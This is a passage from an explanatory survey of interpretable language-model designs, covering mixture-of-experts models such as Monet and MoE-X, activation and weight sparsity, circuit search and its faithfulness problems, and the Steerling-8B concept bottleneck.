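Other examples fit their labels less well. The strongest activations of an expert labelled "Chemical Compounds" include HClO and SO₂, but also "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", so the expert may partly respond to letters followed by numbers. For an expert labelled "Bay Areas", seven of the ten examples are the word "Water" in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". Park and colleagues also had a Monet model describe its own experts in words, but they did not measure how accurate the descriptions were, and they list this as an open question.

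Their ablation experiments are stronger evidence. In a version of Monet trained on code, they removed the experts that the router used mainly for one programming language and measured the share of problems the model could solve within 100 attempts. Removing the Python experts lowered this share by 30.6 percentage points for Python and by an average of 1.1 points for five other languages. Removing the JavaScript experts had the smallest effect, lowering the share by 9.1 points for JavaScript and 1.4 points for the others.

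They did the same for 14 academic subjects. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 5.5 points in the subject whose experts they removed, and rarely changed by more than two points in any other. Accuracy had little room to fall, because models of this size answer about 35 percent of these questions correctly and guessing gives 25 percent. When they tried to remove subjects from an ordinary model, accuracy fell across more subjects, but they had also removed a larger share of the model, about 6 percent of neurons per subject compared with 2.2 percent of Monet's experts.

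Removing experts can also make the model's writing less toxic. Park and colleagues removed the 4.1 percent of experts whose use correlated most strongly with the toxicity of the text. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, the probability of a toxic reply fell from 93 to 77 percent, with no change in average accuracy on the eight tests. Removing 14.4 percent of experts lowered the probability to 56 percent and reduced accuracy by about one point.

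These experiments show that Monet stores knowledge of different subjects in partly separate groups of experts, which is useful for removing knowledge of a subject. The researchers removed large groups of experts at once, so the results do not show that a person can understand what a single expert does.

### MoE-X: choosing the experts with the fewest active neurons

Yang and colleagues made two changes to an ordinary mixture of experts. Each expert in their model, MoE-X, uses the ReLU, which sets many activations to exactly zero. The router also gives priority to experts that it predicts will have few active neurons.

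Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of having a router, so MoE-X estimates the number. It treats each expert's weights as random draws from bell curves whose averages and spreads it can calculate cheaply. The inputs to the expert's neurons then also follow a bell curve, with some average μ and standard deviation s, and the expected number of active neurons is

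D · Φ(μ/s)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ(μ/s) is the probability that an input is above zero. If μ/s is −1 for an expert with 2,048 neurons, the probability is 0.16 and the router expects about 325 active neurons. If μ/s is 0, it expects 1,024. It would choose the expert with 325. Training also adjusts the experts' weights through this estimate, which makes the experts sparser. With an ordinary router, an average of about 313 neurons were active per token, and with this one about 166 were. When the experts used GeLU instead of the ReLU, nearly all 4,096 neurons in the two selected experts were active.

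Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on written records of chess games so that they could measure interpretability without human raters. A record determines the position on the board, so a researcher can check whether a neuron responds to a particular fact, such as a white knight on f3. There are 768 such facts, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

They used two scores, each running from 0 to 1. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron for each fact detects it, averaged across facts and counting both missed cases and false alarms. Reconstruction measures how much of the board a researcher can recover using only neurons that are right at least 95 percent of the time when they signal a fact. All the networks in the table have the same number of active parameters.

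| Network | Task loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet both scored below the ordinary transformer on the chess test. SoLU probably did so because the chess scores count false alarms, including weaker ones, whereas Elhage and colleagues' raters saw only the strongest activations. Yang and colleagues attribute Monet's result to its experts sharing halves, which prevents them from working independently. To activate experts (32, 49) and (7, 12), the router has to select lower halves 32 and 7 and upper halves 49 and 12, which also activates experts (32, 12) and (7, 49). However, chess is a narrow test, and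 Park and colleagues designed Monet for text.

MoE-X did best, but most of its advantage in coverage came from using experts, since the ordinary mixture of experts scored almost the same. Coverage is also calculated using the best neuron for each fact, and the networks with eight experts have four times as many neurons to choose from as the ordinary transformer. In a preliminary experiment, an ordinary network with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, well above MoE-X's 0.428. If the two experiments are comparable, widening an ordinary layer improves coverage more than MoE-X does, but requires computing twice as many neurons per token.

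The gain in reconstruction came mostly from the ReLU, and it depended on how training began. Yang and colleagues copied the weights of an ordinary trained transformer into the experts of this MoE-X and continued training from there. A MoE-X trained from scratch had a reconstruction score of 0.657, worse than the 0.674 of an ordinary transformer that received the extra training. Yang and colleagues explain that each expert sees only a quarter of the tokens and therefore learns more slowly. A developer who follows their method has to train an ordinary model first.

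### MoE-X on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues also trained models on web pages and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average task loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. These are the results on one of four test collections.

| Model | Active parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
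| Ordinary, small | 124 million | 22.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, small | 180 million | 18.4 |
| MoE-X, small | 180 million | 19.4 |
| Ordinary, medium | 354 million | 17.2 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, medium | 555 million | 15.4 |
| MoE-X, medium | 555 million | 14.8 |

MoE-X beat the ordinary models, but it had about 50 percent more active parameters and several times as many in total, so we can learn little from this comparison about how much interpretability worsens performance. The ordinary mixture of experts is a fairer baseline because it has the same size and structure. Across both sizes and all four collections, MoE-X had lower perplexity than this baseline in three comparisons and higher in five. The differences were mostly small, so the changes that Yang and colleagues made for interpretability appear to have worsened performance only slightly.

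A language model judged how interpretable these models were. It read texts that activated a neuron, wrote a short description and then tried to predict from the description which other texts would activate the neuron. On 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, the small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder applied to the small ordinary model. The medium MoE-X did better, but that comparison is uneven because it is a much larger model. Most of the descriptions in the paper concern surface features of the text, such as currency symbols before numbers, hashtags or times of day, so the test may be less informative about neurons that represent abstract ideas.

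### Experts that nobody designed to be interpretable

The chess results suggest that mixture-of-experts models are easier to interpret than ordinary ones, even when their developers only wanted efficiency. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) supports this with evidence from larger language models. It tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from one neuron's activations, and how much adding more neurons helps. One neuron was often nearly as good as many in mixture-of-experts models, but often gave poor results in ordinary ones. Across the twelve models it studies, the paper reports a clearer effect in those that used a smaller share of their experts at a time.

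*The Expert Strikes Back* also finds that whole experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), rather than in broad fields such as biology.

Some of this specialisation may just reflect structure already in the router's input. In a comment on *research log monet peer sparse experts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher described training models partly inspired by Monet. At first, the experts seemed to specialise only in patterns that k-means, a standard clustering method, would also find in the activations they received. A simple router scores experts with a linear formula, so it tends to send similar activations to the same expert. The group later found that the experts specialised in more abstract functions than the clusters showed. The post itself warns that experts may have combined effects that a researcher would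 miss by testing each one alone.

A newer design addresses both cost and readability by making the experts as simple as possible. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, gives each expert a single neuron and removes the activation function. For a token with input z, the layer's output is

Σᵢ gᵢ · (aᵢ · z) · cᵢ

where aᵢ holds the neuron's incoming weights, cᵢ holds its outgoing weights, and the router's score gᵢ is zero for all but eight neurons. The full layer adds up several such sums. Once the router has made its choice, what remains is multiplication and addition, so a researcher can write down the exact matrix that the layer applied to that token.

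Schug compared models trained with the same amount of compute, and the new layer outperformed ordinary feedforward layers at all four compute budgets. Adding a ReLU to each neuron worsened perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1. The drawback is memory use, because the largest models have to store all their feedforward weights but use less than 0.1 percent of them on any token.

The evidence on interpretability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Schug compared tokens by which neurons the router selected for them, and found that the model often uses similar sets of neurons for similar words. The closest matches for "dog" included "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse", though the matches for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. Schug did not measure how many individual neurons a person could understand.

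### Sparse activations for the sake of speed

Activation sparsity does not require experts. In March 2026, researchers at the AI company Sakana AI and the chipmaker NVIDIA published a simpler method. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, used the ReLU in otherwise standard feedforward layers and added an L1 penalty on the activations:

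task loss + λ · (average of |h| over all layers, tokens and neurons)

Here h is a neuron's activation. The penalty has the same form as an interpretability penalty, but its purpose was to save computation. If a neuron's activation is zero, the computer can skip the multiplications that depend on it. But graphics processors are normally much better at regular calculations, so skipping some can slow the work down. Most of the paper describes software that avoids this problem.

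In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer, the recommended penalty reduced the average number of active neurons per layer from 911 to fewer than 30, leaving more than 99 percent at zero. Cetin and colleagues compared models of equal size trained on the same data by their average accuracy on seven tests.

| Parameters | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Change in speed when running | Change in training speed |
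|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, and the larger models gained the most speed. They were also sparser, with an average of 24 active neurons per layer in the largest model and 39 in the smallest.

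Task loss, a more sensitive measure than accuracy on these tests, rose by up to 2 percent at the penalties that left accuracy unchanged. On a loss of 2.5, that would be an increase of 0.05. In the SoLU experiments, a difference of 0.01 corresponded to roughly 5 percent of a model's size, so an increase of 0.05 would make the sparse model equivalent to an ordinary one about a fifth smaller. This is a crude upper estimate because the two groups used different models and data, and the sparse model's faster running would offset part of the disadvantage. Cetin and colleagues also note that the smoother functions that many recent models use instead of the ReLU have a minor but consistent advantage.

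Yang and colleagues found that an L1 penalty barely reduced the number of active neurons in their chess networks and was hard to tune. The newer result shows that the penalty can work well in larger language models. This matters for interpretability because it suggests that developers can make activations very sparse with little loss of accuracy, and might even want to for commercial reasons.

Cetin and colleagues looked at which tokens activated the most neurons. Parts of web addresses and beginnings of contractions such as "doesn" activated few, probably because the next token is easy to predict. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many, as did the first few tokens of a text. These counts don't show what any neuron represents, and Cetin and colleagues did not test whether their neurons were interpretable.

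The penalty may not make neurons monosemantic, because it reduces the number of active neurons without making the layer wider. The network still has to fit all its features into 5,632 neurons. It could do this by letting one neuron respond to several features that rarely occur together, or by representing features with combinations of neurons, since 5,632 neurons form almost 16 million pairs. A researcher studying one token would have about 30 active neurons per layer to examine instead of 911, but each would still have thousands of connections.

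## Weight-sparse transformers: language models with few connections

Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI, tackled the connections between neurons directly. They trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero.

They expected this to discourage superposition too. Suppose five neurons depend on whether the current token is inside a quotation. They need five connections to read that fact if the model stores it in one number, but 15 if the model spreads it over three. When connections are scarce, storing it in one number leaves more of them for other computations.

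### Training with most weights at zero

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and most of them have eight layers. The training data were 35 billion tokens of Python code written by larger OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code. A transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is a channel, and most of these models have 2,048 channels.

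After each ordinary training step, the program keeps only the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, with a limit of two, a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02 would become 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step moves it further from zero than one of the weights kept earlier.

Training starts with a dense model because imposing the full limit from the start worked badly. The limit then tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. Where possible, each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, to reduce the number of neurons that never activate. Keeping only the largest quarter of the activations also helped, but keeping far fewer made the results worse.

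One part of the model stays dense, a table that gives the likelihood of each token following any given token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A person can read any entry directly, and the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty that approximates the number of nonzero weights. On a small language task, it gave a slightly higher loss than the hard limit at every level of sparsity.

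### Finding the circuit for a task

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it chooses a single or double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it chooses between ".add" and "+=" after a variable's name, depending on whether the program defined that variable as a set or a string.

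They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. They gave every node a switch, and switching a node off freezes it at its average activation. A search program looks for the settings that minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes switched on)

where the constant c determines how strongly the search favours small circuits. The number of nodes changes in jumps, as path lengths did in tree regularisation. Here the solution is to give each switch an adjustable number τ and turn the switch on when τ is above zero. When the program works out how to change τ, it treats the switch as if it turned on gradually.

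The search's target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent on the right answer. Circuit size is the number of edges between the remaining nodes, reported as a geometric mean over the 20 tasks. Results depend heavily on the search settings, so the researchers ran 256 searches for each model-task pair.

### How a model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. It relies on an attention head, the part of an attention layer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each earlier token. Multiplying the query by a key gives that token's score. The head outputs an average of the values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores.

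The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron detects quotation marks. It is positive on an opening quote of either kind.
2. A second neuron in that layer classifies the quote. It is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is always the same positive number, so nearly all its attention goes to the opening quote.
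4. The head's output is therefore positive after a double quote and negative after a single one, which makes the matching closing quote more likely.

As an invented example, suppose the query is 2, and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. The scores are then 10 and 0, so the opening quote gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 20), or 99.9 percent, of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the output is almost exactly that value.

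The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough that a researcher could have traced the mechanism without a special task to guide the search. They also found that some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes respond to a single concept across the training data.

### How a model counts brackets, and when it fails

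A second task asks whether one closing bracket or two should end a list in Python. Two are correct if the list is nested, meaning it is inside another list. The model has no counter, so it uses an average:

1. The token for an opening bracket activates three channels, which together act as a bracket detector.
2. An attention head gives every earlier token about the same share of attention. Its output is the average of the detector over the whole text, which serves as a measure of nesting depth.
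3. A second head uses this average as its query. When the average is low, its attention goes to a fixed "sink" that contributes nothing. When the average is high enough, the head activates a channel that makes two closing brackets more likely.

If this explanation is right, the model should make particular mistakes. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the model predicts two brackets when the average is above 0.15.

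| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and very long nested lists made it predict only one. The long lists caused the same error in the complete model, not just the pruned circuit, and in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than an ablation test, because the researchers used the explanation to predict behaviour on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

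The bracket circuit was much harder to isolate than the quote circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and another 59 nodes that the explanation leaves out have 1,217. The researchers removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and strengthened two nodes to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without the task.

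Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place again. They describe this circuit as only partly interpretable.

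### Is a circuit with fewer edges really simpler?

The main quantitative comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on the training data. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's.

The circuits also passed tests of sufficiency and necessity. A circuit could still do its task when every other node was frozen at its average, and performance collapsed when only the circuit was frozen. The necessity test is more informative because the search had selected circuits for sufficiency but not for necessity.

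However, counting edges favors sparse models. Suppose a circuit contains ten neurons that read from ten channels. A dense model connects every neuron to every channel, so its circuit has 100 edges, even if most of them hardly matter. A sparse model's circuit with the same 20 nodes might have only ten edges. Part of the sixteenfold difference could therefore come from removing connections throughout the model, even if each task still needs as many nodes.

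*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) describes a replication that counts nodes instead of edges. Drori trained four small two-layer models on simple English stories, one dense with 1.4 million weights and three sparse with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. On two tasks that required choosing a pronoun, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's at the same task loss. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. Sparse training therefore seems to reduce the number of nodes as well as connections, though not equally for every task.

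### Sparsity, width and the frontier

Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model while keeping the total number of weights fixed shrinks its circuits but raises its loss, which moves the model along the capability-interpretability frontier. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks its circuits and lowers its loss, which improves the frontier.

Widening the model makes each neuron easier to interpret because the same number of connections is spread over more neurons. Suppose a matrix joins 2,000 channels to 2,000 neurons with 20,000 nonzero weights, an average of ten per neuron. Doubling the channels and neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowers the average to five. The wider model can still do everything the narrower one could, since it could leave the new neurons unused. But the matrix now has 16 million entries instead of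 four million, and the extra zeros take a lot of compute on current hardware.

Training for longer on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so developers cannot assume that the usual ways of improving a model will also make it more interpretable.

The largest models in these experiments had tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues report that building larger models while keeping them interpretable "remains a challenge". They hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, but consider it unlikely that weight-sparse models will ever match the most advanced models.

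### Why the models are expensive to train and run

These models require the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute mentioned earlier, even though 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero and multiplying by zero is unnecessary.

The main reason is that graphics processors get nearly all their speed from tensor cores, which multiply large solid blocks of numbers. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, the tensor cores perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. When nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights and more than 32,000 zeros, and the tensor cores multiply them all.

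A program can skip the zeros by using the slower part of the chip. At one nonzero weight in 1,000, this removes 99.9 percent of the multiplications but makes the remaining ones about 16 times slower, so the program can run at most about 60 times faster. Fetching scattered numbers from memory reduces this speedup further. Gao and colleagues found that the slower part of the chip was the better choice when fewer than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero.

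Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. To decide which weights to keep, the program computes a change for every weight, including those at zero, by multiplying two dense matrices. The optimiser stores running averages for every weight, and discarding most of them made training noticeably worse. The model also starts dense and becomes sparse only gradually. The researchers wrote faster software for sparse models but could not use it with their training method.

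NVIDIA's chips support one regular pattern of sparsity, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights. This can at most double the speed, and the researchers usually gained less. They expect better software and training methods to reduce the inefficiency but not eliminate it. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need space for wiring to connect any weight to any arithmetic unit, so it could not fit as much computing power as a chip designed for dense blocks.

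In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the paper's first author, Leo Gao, describes the need to train a special model as a "terrible cost", but one he accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. The zero weights guarantee that most features do not interact at all, which rules out interference weights, the unwanted connections that superposition creates.

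### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models might help explain ordinary models even if they take too much compute to replace them. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a sparse model to match the computations of an already trained dense model step by step. Before each attention or feedforward layer, they added a bridge, a pair of simple functions that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

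Training minimises the sum of these terms:

task loss + translation error + difference(dense to sparse) + difference(sparse to dense)

The translation error measures how inaccurately the bridges convert activations. The last two terms measure how far the predictions of hybrid models are from those of the dense model. One term uses hybrids that run the dense model up to some layer, translate the activations and finish with the sparse model. The other uses hybrids that start with the sparse model and finish with the dense one. Training uses only hybrids that switch once, because eight places to switch would allow 256 possible mixtures.

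The researchers tested two of these sparse models, each with four layers and bridged to the same dense model. In the first test, they found the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type. They gave the model a string that opened with a double quote, changed the channel as if the quote had been single, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second test, they altered a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", where none belongs, but the effect was weaker.

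These tests show that a bridge can turn a readable change in one model into a meaningful change in the other, but not that both models use the same circuit. The dense model could store the type of quote in the same layer and process it differently. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is only indirect evidence that sparse and dense models have similar circuits.

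A cheaper way to get sparse connections from a finished model appeared in August 2026. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

The product passes through a set of intermediate units. Matrix A determines which inputs each unit receives, and B determines which outputs it affects. Since both are sparse, each unit has few connections, and researchers can switch it off or include it in a circuit like any other node. The method doesn't require training a new language model. In tests that replaced a single matrix, it used less than 1 percent of the data that competing methods needed, and it worked on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters.

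Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2, though they had to adjust the nonzero values afterwards. Their method avoids most of the computation that weight-sparse training requires. However, it can only rearrange what the dense model has already learned, whereas training with sparse weights can lead a model to learn simpler computations.

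### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a node does in one task, but the same node may do something else in other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) therefore examines single weights across a broad sample of text. For each weight, the method has three steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
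2. Ask a language model to write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".
3. On new text, set the weight to zero except where the best rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Then do the opposite, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply.

A rule passes if the first test recovers at least 75 percent of the loss and the second at most 25 percent. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, restoring it where the rule applies must recover at least 0.0003. The rule must also apply to no more than half the tokens, since a rule that covered nearly every token would pass easily.

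The study covered two sparse models, one from OpenAI and one from Drori, and two dense ones. In the version presented at the ICML conference, 17 to 35 percent of the sparse models' nonzero weights passed the test, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the dense models. A revised version gives 12 to 31 percent for the sparse models. Retesting each weight on several fresh samples of text showed that almost all the dense models' successes were luck, while many of the sparse models' held up.

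One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits. A weight in the string-closing circuit was harder to describe. The same quotation mark can open or close a string, so no rule about a single token worked, but a rule that used the previous eight tokens passed.

Most of the rules just list particular tokens. They describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. At least two thirds of the nonzero weights have no rule that passes. The percentages vary by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the sparse models did better with all four language models tested. The result is still useful support for weight-sparse training because it does not depend on finding a small circuit.

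### When a small circuit misleads

The search for a circuit freezes most of a model and finds a combination of the remaining nodes that does the task. The complete model may never have used that combination, and this error can make the result look better. Drori found several signs of it in the small English models.

The first came from a meaningless task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man. For example, "when rita went to the woods," had to be followed by "when". The model had no reason to learn this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about ten nodes. A small circuit that does a task is therefore weak evidence that the model contains a mechanism for it.

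In the sensible version, the complete model used an attention head that focused on the person's name, while the pruned circuit gave every token equal attention. This worked because the circuit's remaining value nodes responded only to names, so averaging over the whole sentence gave the same information. Individual nodes also changed roles. For example, one was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the complete model.

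The most serious problem was that many circuits failed on new inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the last word refers to the first person named. Every sentence in the search data had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first name or by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name. When both people had the same gender, Drori's complete model gave the correct word a probability of 81 percent, so it cannot have relied on the second method. Out of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that used only the second method and almost always failed when both people had the same gender.

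Some of these errors may come from Drori's version of the search, which set unused nodes to zero instead of their average. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, and later concluded that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, however, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about 100 nodes. A second cause is normalisation, which also complicated the results for SoLU. Pruning weakens the signals that reach the end of the model, and the final normalisation step amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than in the complete model. Preventing this made the circuits considerably larger but improved their behaviour on new sentences in only one of the two models tested.

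Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training, which seems right. The search can also find a real mechanism, since the bracket circuit it found predicted mistakes that the complete model later made. But researchers cannot tell from a circuit's size whether it is faithful or misleading.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and in one of their experiments it conflicted with another measure of interpretability. They replaced every activation in a circuit with one of two values, low or high. If the circuit still works, a person can understand each node as a simple yes or no and ignore its exact strength. Making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits, but these generally worked less well after the replacement, though the results were noisy.

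Small circuits also appear in models without sparse weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a model with only eight active neurons per layer and ordinary dense connections, and needed a median of 12 neurons to reproduce its prediction for a single prompt. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that even in ordinary models, circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. These counts leave out connections, where weight-sparse models have their clearest advantage.

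Post-hoc tools can mislead in a similar way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a tool that replaces a model's feedforward layers with learned features. On a toy problem with a known solution, the tool matched the model's behaviour but turned a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps.

A better measure would test what people can do with an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, suggest comparing how well people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation. The bracket experiment was an informal version of this test, run by the researchers who had found the circuit.

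The search could also be stricter. A reply to Drori's post suggests letting an adversary switch off whichever supposedly irrelevant nodes would do the most damage. A circuit that works only because certain nodes are off would then fail. The adversary would have to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. As a next step, Drori proposes finding a search method that passes a good test of faithfulness, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

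## Steerling-8B: a concept bottleneck in a large language model

Weight-sparse training makes the connections in every layer easier to read, but it takes too much computing power for large models. In Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, the company Guide Labs changed much less of the network. It kept the transformer layers and added a concept bottleneck just before the output. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

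Sun and colleagues added at most 14 concepts to an existing text-generation model, while Steerling learned 33,732 named concepts from the start of its training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model with concepts in this way carries a small penalty that does not grow with the model's size, and that larger models of this kind are easier to interpret.

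### Writing by filling in blanks

Steerling is a masked diffusion model, which learns by filling in blanks, whereas most language models write from left to right. During training, a random share of the tokens are replaced with a mask token, and the task loss measures how well the model predicts the hidden ones. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks, fills them in over several steps in any order, and then starts the next block. Each prediction can depend only on tokens in the same block and earlier blocks.

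Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually covers a phrase, and the model can process a whole phrase at once. The mask also helps to measure how much each word of a prompt matters, which researchers often do by blanking out the word and seeing how the output changes. An ordinary model isn't trained on such blanks, so its output may be meaningless, but masks were a regular part of Steerling's training. The concept module does not depend on diffusion, and the researchers also tested it on models that generate text from left to right.

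### An exact sum of concepts

For each token, the transformer's last layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state h. An ordinary model computes the output scores directly from h. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ comes from the known concepts, which have names, and û comes from 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and an embedding, which is a list of 4,096 numbers that stays fixed after training. k̂ is the sum of the known concepts' embeddings, each multiplied by its activation, and û is computed the same way from the unknown concepts.

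The score for a possible token y is the product of the hidden state and that token's output weights W_y. Since this step only multiplies and adds, the score splits into the same three parts:

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

This invented example uses a hidden state of two numbers, (3, 2), instead of 4,096. The output weights for the token "dose" are (1, 0.5), so its score is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

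| Part | Activation × embedding | Vector | Contribution to "dose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "medicine" | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.80 |
| Known concept "formal tone" | 0.5 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Unknown concept | 0.8 × (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.20 |
| Residual | what remains | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.75 |
| Total | | (3, 2) | 4.00 |

If a user removes the "medicine" row and leaves the others alone, the score falls by exactly 1.8. The finished model uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones for each token, so a user has at most 160 contributions to look at.

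### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for a general language model, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas. It worked in three stages:

1. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, read 44 million short passages and gave each several tags. For a passage about a Pokémon game, the tags included "video-games" and "informational-guide". This produced about 14 million different tags.
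2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups with similar meanings. Mistral scored the groups for coherence, which removed about 17,000, and named the rest. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. The researchers added 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and subjects relevant to AI alignment.
3. The researchers trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the labelled passages. It then labelled the whole training collection of 11 billion passages, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

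The labels Steerling learned from are therefore another model's predictions, and many fit only loosely. Mistral rated their relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is weakly present and 3 means moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the labels from the third stage averaged 2.94. On small samples from the earlier stages, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

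Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the concept names made sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people read these lists without seeing the concept names. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their responses, were unsure in 27 percent, and found the list incoherent in 17 percent.

In a second round, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where the names came from.

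| Source of the name | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

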